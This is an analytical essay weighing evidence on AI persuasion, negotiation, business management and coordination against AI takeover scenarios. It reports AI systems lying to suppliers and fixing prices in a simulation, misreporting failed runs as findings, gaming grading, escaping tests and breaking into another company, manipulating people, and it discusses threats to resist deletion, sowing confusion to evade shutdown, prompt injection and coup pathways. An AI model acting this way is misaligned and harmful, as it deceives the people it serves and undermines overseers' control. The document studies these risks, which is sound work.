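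Most of the physicists, engineers and inventors in the historical cases were far ahead in only one kind of skill. If AI systems are far ahead in social as well as technical skill, those cases are a poor guide to what AI could do. Social skill includes changing people's minds, winning their lasting trust and controlling institutions. An AI might change someone's mind about a tax in fifteen minutes. To win lasting trust, it would need that person to keep coming back and to follow advice they cannot check. To control an institution, it would need staff to obey it even when they disagreed. Most of the good experiments test whether AI can change people's minds.

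### Persuading strangers by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI competed with several groups of people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

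| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
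| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 paid hours of research and 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the person's group.

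Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

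At the same speed, the models argued about as well as world-class debaters, which takes real social skill. They came out ahead because they wrote faster, a technical advantage that would probably shrink in a spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people usually talk at around 150, and a listener cannot take in much more from an AI than from a person. The experiment also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign worker could do in real life.

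The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants also found Claude more empathetic than the canvassers. But the canvassers were typing rather than talking face to face, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

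In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated. The AI's effect on opinions lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect, but few people stayed persuaded for long after one conversation.

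### Persuasion in everyday use

People rarely sit down for a quarter of an hour with a stranger who wants to change their mind. In a field experiment with 3,160 participants, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

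- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
- Another used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions.
- The rest used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If that effect faded as fast as in Hackenburg's experiments, where about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 within a year.

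The most likely reason for the difference is that people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the hidden instructions had few chances to work. The result is therefore better evidence that chatbots lack opportunities to persuade than that they lack the skill. The experiment covered only one policy and eight weeks. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election if one company's chatbot reached most voters, since moving 1 percent of voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 2 points.

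The social scientist Felix Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Saving a quarter to a half of its costs would help a campaign, but its rivals can buy the same models.

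The economist Karthik Tadepalli is more sceptical. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so their effects should be visible, but finds no evidence of them in the real world. This is a reasonable challenge to the view that AI will soon gain power through persuasion. However, a shift of 1 or 2 points in an election would be hard to detect without an experiment, and those responsible would have good reason to keep quiet.

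An AI can reach more people than any canvasser, but tailoring its message to each of them may not add much. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages did much better than one generic message. Simon describes a larger British study, with more than 42,000 participants, in which conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than static messages but personalisation added little. A campaign could therefore get much of the benefit from one good leaflet written by an AI.

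### From persuasion to trust

Dwarkesh Patel argues that power mostly comes from authority and trust, and a model can be persuasive without gaining either. For example, people may accept an AI's argument because they see no point in resisting it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people thought an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its opinion was fixed.

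In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to evaluate campaign outreach, instead of measuring whether it changed their views. They report that people judged outreach less favorably when it used AI. A campaign that used an AI could therefore persuade people and still lose their goodwill.

An AI can also gain trust it does not deserve. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model shifted belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI afterwards than those who heard the case against it. But a later correction reversed the effect on their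 beliefs, so an AI that relied on deception would have to keep people away from corrections.

AI seems to weaken people's views more easily than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident, even when the AI argued for what they already believed. If this is generally true, AI would be more useful for dividing a rival's supporters than for building a movement.

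Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back within days. Their attachment only delayed its removal. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT again in February 2026, when, according to the company, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

### Bargaining

In 2022, Meta's program Cicero learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies simultaneously. Players must persuade people whose interests conflict with theirs. One part of Cicero planned moves, and another wrote messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

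A 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero planned its moves in Diplomacy better than people did but was worse at deceiving and persuading. This suggests that its negotiating was not the main reason it won. Better planning could make up for weaker social skill in this game because the rules forced every player to accept the result of a battle, whereas a government that loses an argument can change the rules.

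Language models have since become much better at conversation. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Friendly agents generally got better results, as friendly people often do, while domineering ones were good at taking a larger share of a deal. Some entrants also hid instructions in messages to take over the model that read them. This technique, called prompt injection, exploits a weakness that has no direct equivalent in human negotiators.

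In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, copies of Claude represented 69 employees in an office marketplace for real belongings and negotiated 186 sales. In parallel versions of the market, people with a more capable model got better prices, and those with a weaker one did not notice they were doing worse. This is some evidence that generally better models are also better negotiators. But the goods were cheap, the people were colleagues, and both sides had AI agents, so the experiment cannot show how Claude would do against an experienced trade negotiator. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that negotiators, salespeople and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

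### Running a business

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It found unusual products quickly, but it ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

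In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added another AI agent as chief executive. The shop expanded to other cities, and in most weeks it no longer lost money. The AI chief executive was of limited help because it approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused.

The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, and its reporters tried to make it fail. They persuaded the AI to give everything away, including a PlayStation. When the AI chief executive tried to restore prices, a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending its powers, and the agents accepted them. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

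People who run organisations are constantly asked for favours, so resisting persuasion matters as much as being persuasive. A model that can beat a champion debater may still treat a forged document as genuine. Newer models may be harder to fool, but companies train chatbots to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, which is a disadvantage when running an organisation.

Models do better in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average, partly by lying to suppliers and promising a refund that it did not pay. In a version with competitors, it also fixed prices. The simulation rewarded this behaviour, but a shopkeeper who did the same in a real town would lose trust and customers, and perhaps face prosecution.

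In 2026, Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco where an AI agent chose the products and interviewed and hired human staff. The staff formally worked for Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay. None of these experiments showed that an AI could control a business against its owners' wishes, because the owners could overrule it or switch it off.

People at AI companies also still make the main decisions about research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The agents can influence those decisions through the results they report, much as Weber's officials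 influenced ministers, but have no authority to make them.

### Working in groups

Early tests of how well copies of an AI cooperate were disappointing, even though the copies start with the same knowledge. In CooperBench, which Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues released in January 2026, two coding agents each add a feature to the same program and can send each other messages. The pairs succeeded about 30 percent less often than a single agent that did both jobs. Their messages were often vague or late, and the agents sometimes broke promises about which part of the code they would change.

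Whether AI agents do better in a team than alone depends on the task. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. A team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the agents could divide up the work. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

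In late 2025, Microsoft researchers found that buyers in a simulated market of AI buyers and sellers tended to accept the first offer they received. This made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Human institutions prevent this with procedures such as sealed bids with a deadline, which agents could also use.

All three studies used models that are now about a year old. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted as a group, so newer systems can evidently work together on at least some technical tasks. It is less clear how well they would cooperate over months, as members of a political party or an army must.

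### Uneven ability at work

AI systems are also very uneven within technical work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight.

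The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65 percent of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. The models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of the test runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

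Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two have roughly equal scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

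Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5 percent when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 has since completed 15.8 percent, which means a client would still reject more than five in six of its projects.

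In these results, AI persuades strangers better than experts do yet often fails at writing one kind of code, so its strengths and weaknesses do not divide neatly into technical and social. AI seems to be strong where someone can check the result quickly. A computer can verify a proof, and an experimenter can measure an opinion after 14 minutes. It takes years to find out whether a manager chose the right deputy or a politician the right ally, so developers have much less to train on.

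### What a common factor would show

If technical and social skill came from the same underlying ability, AI's progress in mathematics would be a warning that it was also progressing in politics. Psychologists look for such abilities with factor analysis, checking whether people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If a model's score on each test is 0.8 times its general ability plus something specific to that test, with scores and ability measured in standard deviations, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Researchers who find correlations like this among many tests can infer that a common factor accounts for much of the variation in scores.

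Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found this pattern in 2024 across 591 models and 12 tests. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the variation on standard benchmarks. But these tests mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They do not measure whether a model can persuade a voter or run a shop.

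The closest thing to a social test in this kind of research is usually a questionnaire. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, how best to calm an angry colleague. The models averaged 81 percent and people 56 percent. These tests don't measure whether a model acts on what it knows. Claude gave a discount to a customer who demanded one, though it may well have known the textbook response.

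Even a common factor that covered bargaining and management would not show that technical training improves social skill. Models with more data and computing power may be better at both mathematics and persuasion, even if training a model only on mathematics would not make it more persuasive. A common factor also describes how models compare with one another, not with people. Models could rank in the same order on mathematics and shopkeeping even if all of them outperformed mathematicians and lost money running a shop.

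The best models still differ in specific skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those they tested and Grok the least.

The British study that Simon describes gives more direct evidence about where persuasive skill comes from. It compared 19 models and found that larger ones were more persuasive, as a common factor would predict, but that additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more. Developers also train most chatbots on human ratings, which reward answers people like, so today's models are well practised at pleasing people. A system trained almost entirely on proofs and code might be much less persuasive. Researchers could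 test this by training one of two copies of a model further on mathematics alone, then comparing how well each persuades and bargains.

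## What the evidence implies for AI takeover scenarios

If an AI needs people to put it in charge, it matters a lot whether training it on mathematics also makes it more persuasive. This hardly matters if the AI can build irresistible weapons, because it then doesn't need people's consent.

Researchers mostly describe four kinds of takeover: overwhelming technology, economic displacement, coups by people who control AI, and institutions handing their decisions to AI. A real takeover could combine several of them. Listing the premises of each makes it easier to see where technical ability has to become power, and which evidence bears on that step.

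### Overwhelming technology

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of this scenario. In outline:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, or build better successors, very quickly.
2. It gets far ahead of every rival, including other AI systems, before any of them can catch up.
3. It invents technology that people cannot resist, and gets that technology built.
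4. It wants control of the world and acts before anyone stops it.

Technical ability becomes power at premise 3, by force. Nobody has to vote for the AI, trust it or take its orders.

Whether the leading AI developer gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on both how far ahead it is and how fast AI improves. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. Its AI is about 9 percent better if AI abilities double every two years, but eight times as good if they double every month. Nobody has a good unit for AI ability, so these numbers only illustrate how a small lead could suddenly become a large one. The lead would vanish if a rival stole the model.

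Yudkowsky and Soares reach the more extreme conclusion in their 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They expect it to have goals that nobody intended, and to kill people because they are in its way. They do not claim to know what technology it would use. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a much stronger program cannot guess its moves but can guess who will win. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a separate statement of the case that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, points out how quickly machines can pass through the range of human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

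The chess comparison depends on the AI having enough pieces. A grandmaster playing without a queen can still beat a beginner, but nobody can checkmate with only a king. An AI in a data centre needs laboratories and factories, and at first it needs people to run them. Even in the story Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate their argument, the escaped AI relies on human helpers for a while. An AI in this position therefore needs enough social skill to hire or trick people, but it doesn't need to make them accept its right to rule.

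Premise 3 is the weakest, and the evidence on it from military history is mixed. When the gap in weapons was very wide, as at Omdurman, the better-armed side won with few losses, though it still needed a railway and local soldiers. When the gap was smaller, the weaker side often survived by hiding, buying the same weapons or waiting for the stronger side to give up. So the scenario is implausible for an AI whose lead is no larger than the leads past armies had.

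Defenders of the takeover scenario can answer that guerrillas win because the stronger side wants something from the people it is fighting. The United States wanted a friendly government in Afghanistan, which it could not get by killing everyone. An AI with robots to do its work would not need anyone's taxes, labour or votes. It could avoid having to govern people, a problem that has defeated many technically superior armies. Battle statistics are therefore a better guide to this scenario than statistics on occupations and insurgencies.

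How soon an AI could build such technology also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. But they expect a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, as Luuk's model also implies.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the possibility that an AI might neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence with no gaps. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. It adds that fear of such a breakthrough could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was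 unjustified.

Some writers think AI could win by force without superhuman technology. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated. Experiments from about a year ago found that AI agents often cooperated badly. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of OpenAI's agents that chose leaders and worked together to get resources and internet access in summer 2026. None of the groups lasted long, but they make large-scale coordination more plausible than the earlier experiments did.

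### Catastrophe without control

Sotala's lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, requires only the ability to cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI could turn this into control if:

1. it became superhuman in a few dangerous fields;
2. it could use them to cause a catastrophe;
3. governments gave in to its threats, or the damage left them too weak to resist.

The United States won few concessions from Stalin while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on military threats also suggest that the ability to destroy things is more useful for keeping what one has than for taking what others have. An AI might therefore be able to use threats to stop its developers from deleting it, but find it much harder to make a government obey its orders.

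This evidence makes a successful takeover less likely, but it offers little reassurance that an AI won't cause a catastrophe by attempting one. An AI that gave itself a 5 percent chance of winning might still attack if it expected only a 1 percent chance of getting what it wanted by waiting. An AI that expected to be deleted might have nothing to lose by attacking, unlike Stalin and Truman, who could have lost their countries.

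### Economic displacement

People could also lose control without any AI planning it, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument is roughly this:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work, including management, public administration and art.
2. Competition forces firms and governments to use it, because those that refuse fall behind.
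3. Firms and states no longer depend on people's work, so they pay less attention to what people want.
4. People fail to reverse the change, partly because the firms that profit from it influence laws and public opinion.

The second premise is ordinary economics. Suppose firms in an industry spend 90 cents to make a product they sell for a dollar. If AI lets most of them make it for 60 cents and competition lowers the price to 80 cents, a firm that keeps its human staff loses 10 cents on every sale and eventually closes.

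Premise 3 is the step at which technical ability becomes power, and it doesn't require anyone to seize anything. The slaves in Weber's example had no power even though their owners needed their work, but workers who can strike and taxpayers who can vote do have some. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens think.

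Oil-rich countries are the closest precedent, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found, using data going back to 1800, that oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a state needs less of its citizens' money, but Norway still needs its citizens to work in its hospitals and serve in its army.

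Other evidence makes a rapid version of this scenario unlikely. General-purpose technologies have usually taken decades to spread, and AI agents still fail most freelance projects. Governments have also defeated very rich firms, and in 2026 American voters turned against candidates the AI industry supported.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they are describing a slow process, and that the US government broke up Standard Oil and AT&T when every state still depended on human labour. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make them richer still. Nordhaus's finding that customers get most of the benefit of inventions is also a weak objection, since people could enjoy very cheap goods while losing the bargaining power they had as workers.

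A better objection is that someone would still own the AI systems. If shareholders and ministers can overrule them, most people have lost power to a few other people, which is bad but not an AI takeover. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners also stopped directing the systems that act for them. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

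### Coups with AI soldiers and officials

A small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, argue Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The scenario has four main premises:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.
2. A head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company gains control of such systems. The systems might openly obey only that person, have a secret loyalty to them, or be unavailable to anyone else.
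3. The systems replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need.
4. Courts, other parts of the government and the public cannot stop the coup in time.

An AI-enabled coup would be a takeover by people, but it could lead to one by AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that whoever attempted such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. Systems with other goals might then keep the power for themselves.

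Coups often fail because people refuse to cooperate. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge of the government. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed two days after it began. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson also notes that the rest of the government and important businesses may not cooperate with a military coup.

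These failures make an AI-enabled coup more worrying, because AI soldiers and officials would remove the need for human cooperation, which Kapp failed to get. The danger depends on armed forces giving AI systems control of a great many weapons (premise 3).

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that AI systems will take over. He commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of their equipment is guarded and offline, and needs people to operate it. Even the drones they call "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and need a crew to launch them. The armed forces also change slowly. Some cavalry units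 still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to rush to adopt AI because of rivalry between countries. Cotra goes further, arguing that every military would eventually depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI. The war in Ukraine gives them some support, since both armies reorganised around drones within about three years, and Steckler's examples of slow change are mostly from peacetime. Still, people fly most of Ukraine's drones, and buying a new weapon is very different from letting it choose whose orders to follow.

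A takeover is more plausible when it starts with someone who already has authority. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Takeovers by company leaders add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it. These figures are largely guesses, but the lower estimate for companies fits the history of Standard Oil, Ant Group and the East India Company, all of which eventually lost to a state.

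### Persuasion and delegated authority

Institutions could also give AI power voluntarily. Sotala's corporate adviser, whose advice nobody dares to ignore, is a small example. For the same thing to happen to a whole society:

1. AI must give better advice than people on important decisions.
2. People must come to rely on it so much that they stop checking.
3. Institutions must let it decide, and their staff must carry out decisions they dislike.
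4. People must be unable to take the power back when its aims turn out to differ from theirs.

In this scenario AI gains power through authority, so premise 3 matters most. The history of scientists in politics counts against it, since governments took the atomic scientists' advice only when it suited them. The persuasion experiments are only slightly more favourable, because AI can change a stranger's mind but most of the effect fades within months. One AI manager also accepted forged board minutes, which shows that it is not ready to run an institution.

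The best historical support for AI takeover scenarios is Weber's account of officials who steered their rulers without formal authority over them. An AI that drafted a ministry's reports and carried out its decisions could gain similar influence, especially if the minister had no other source of information. This makes quiet influence more plausible than open rule. The ministry could still bring in a competing model to check the first one.

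An AI might also receive authority from people who want it to rule. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that many people in effective altruism, a movement that has shaped AI safety research and Anthropic, support handing control of humanity's future to AI. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community agrees. Amodei denies holding this view. The estimate comes from a critic and may be too high. Williams also notes that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. But a few developers who believed in it could do more to bring it about than a persuasive chatbot could, because developers decide what AI systems may control.

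Christiano suggests a less demanding use of social skill. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. In his scenario, if a government tried to shut the AI down, the AI could spread so much confusion that people would not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company.

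Confusing and dividing people is much easier than getting them to obey. Cortés benefited from divisions among his opponents, and experiments have found AI better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people while breaking out of a test. Confusion would not give an AI control, but it could delay resistance while the AI gained control by other means.

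### If technical skill does not bring authority

Scientists, engineers and inventors have rarely gained authority through technical skill alone. If the same is true of AI, some scenarios suffer much more than others:

| Scenario | Where ability becomes power | Main evidence | Effect on plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming technology | AI gets irresistible weapons built | Wars and conquests | Lower for a modest lead, unclear for an enormous one |
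| Major strategic advantage | Governments give in to threats | Nuclear coercion | Lower for control, little changed for catastrophe |
| Economic displacement | Firms and states stop needing people | Diffusion of technology, oil-rich states | Lower for a fast version, little changed for a slow one |
| AI-enabled coup | Loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials | Failed coups, adoption of new weapons | Higher for heads of government than for companies |
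| Delegated authority | Institutions obey AI | Experts in politics, persuasion experiments | Lower for open rule, higher for quiet influence |

The evidence counts most against the delegated authority scenario, which consists of people accepting an AI's right to decide. It also counts against AI-enabled coups, since someone has to put AI systems in command of weapons and offices before those systems can replace anyone. If generals and parliaments refuse, the plotter has no AI soldiers. This objection is weaker when the plotter is a president who can order the armed forces to use the systems. The AI then acts under the president's authority, much as DOGE's engineers did.

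Economic displacement requires much less acceptance. Customers need not think an AI should run the country to buy its cheaper product, and millions of such purchases could still put human firms out of business. An AI with overwhelming technology would require even less acceptance, though it would need some helpers at the start. The evidence that physicists seldom become presidents therefore has little bearing on either scenario. The evidence on weapons, factories and the spread of technology is more relevant.

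Sceptics and defenders also combine probabilities differently. Steckler argues that no single obstacle is insurmountable but that an AI would have to overcome all of them. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 50 percent chance, the whole scenario has about a 3 percent chance. Sotala stresses that there are many possible routes to catastrophe. If four independent routes each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 percent. Halving the chances of the two routes that depend most on authority would reduce this only to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and the actual routes are not independent, since all of them require very capable AI. But both methods are legitimate, and an argument against one scenario does not refute the others.

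### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

In November 2026, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth as humans do now. The president could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. He put the chance at about a coin flip if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. In his interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

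The warning attracted attention partly because Christiano had long been one of the more optimistic safety researchers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Field's *Sock puppets* (2026), his worry about models' motives is that training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

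*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the scenario Christiano described to Patel. A group of AI agents takes control of the company that made it and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the systems that depend on the internet and finally overthrow the American government. The agents succeed mainly through overwhelming technology, with some help from human allies. The early steps are more plausible now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and broken into another company.

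Steckler takes those escapes seriously but disputes the last step. An AI that controlled the internet would still face armed people whose weapons are not connected to it. It would have to capture those weapons, build its own or convince the armed forces not to fight. He thinks each of these would take long enough for people to notice and respond. Christiano is less confident that they would respond in time. He thinks AI could go from having moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months, and wants developers to stop training more capable models until they have better ways to slow down.

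Their disagreement is largely about whether thinking or building would take longer. Progress in mathematics and programming supports Christiano on the speed of AI research, but it is not direct evidence about factories or armies. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described almost the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. So the past year's evidence has mostly changed his view of when superhuman AI will arrive, while the reasoning that links superhuman ability to control is much the same as it was a decade ago.

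The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that step more generally. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that intelligence is not a magic power to achieve any goal, because knowledge comes from testing ideas against reality. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returns to the subject in a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander and Kokotajlo helped write, in which a superintelligence brings peace and prosperity before killing almost everyone in 2030. The title refers to the year superhuman AI arrives. Pinker points out that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year when they published the scenario in April 2025, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Missing that date would embarrass the forecasters but would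 not show that superintelligence would be harmless.

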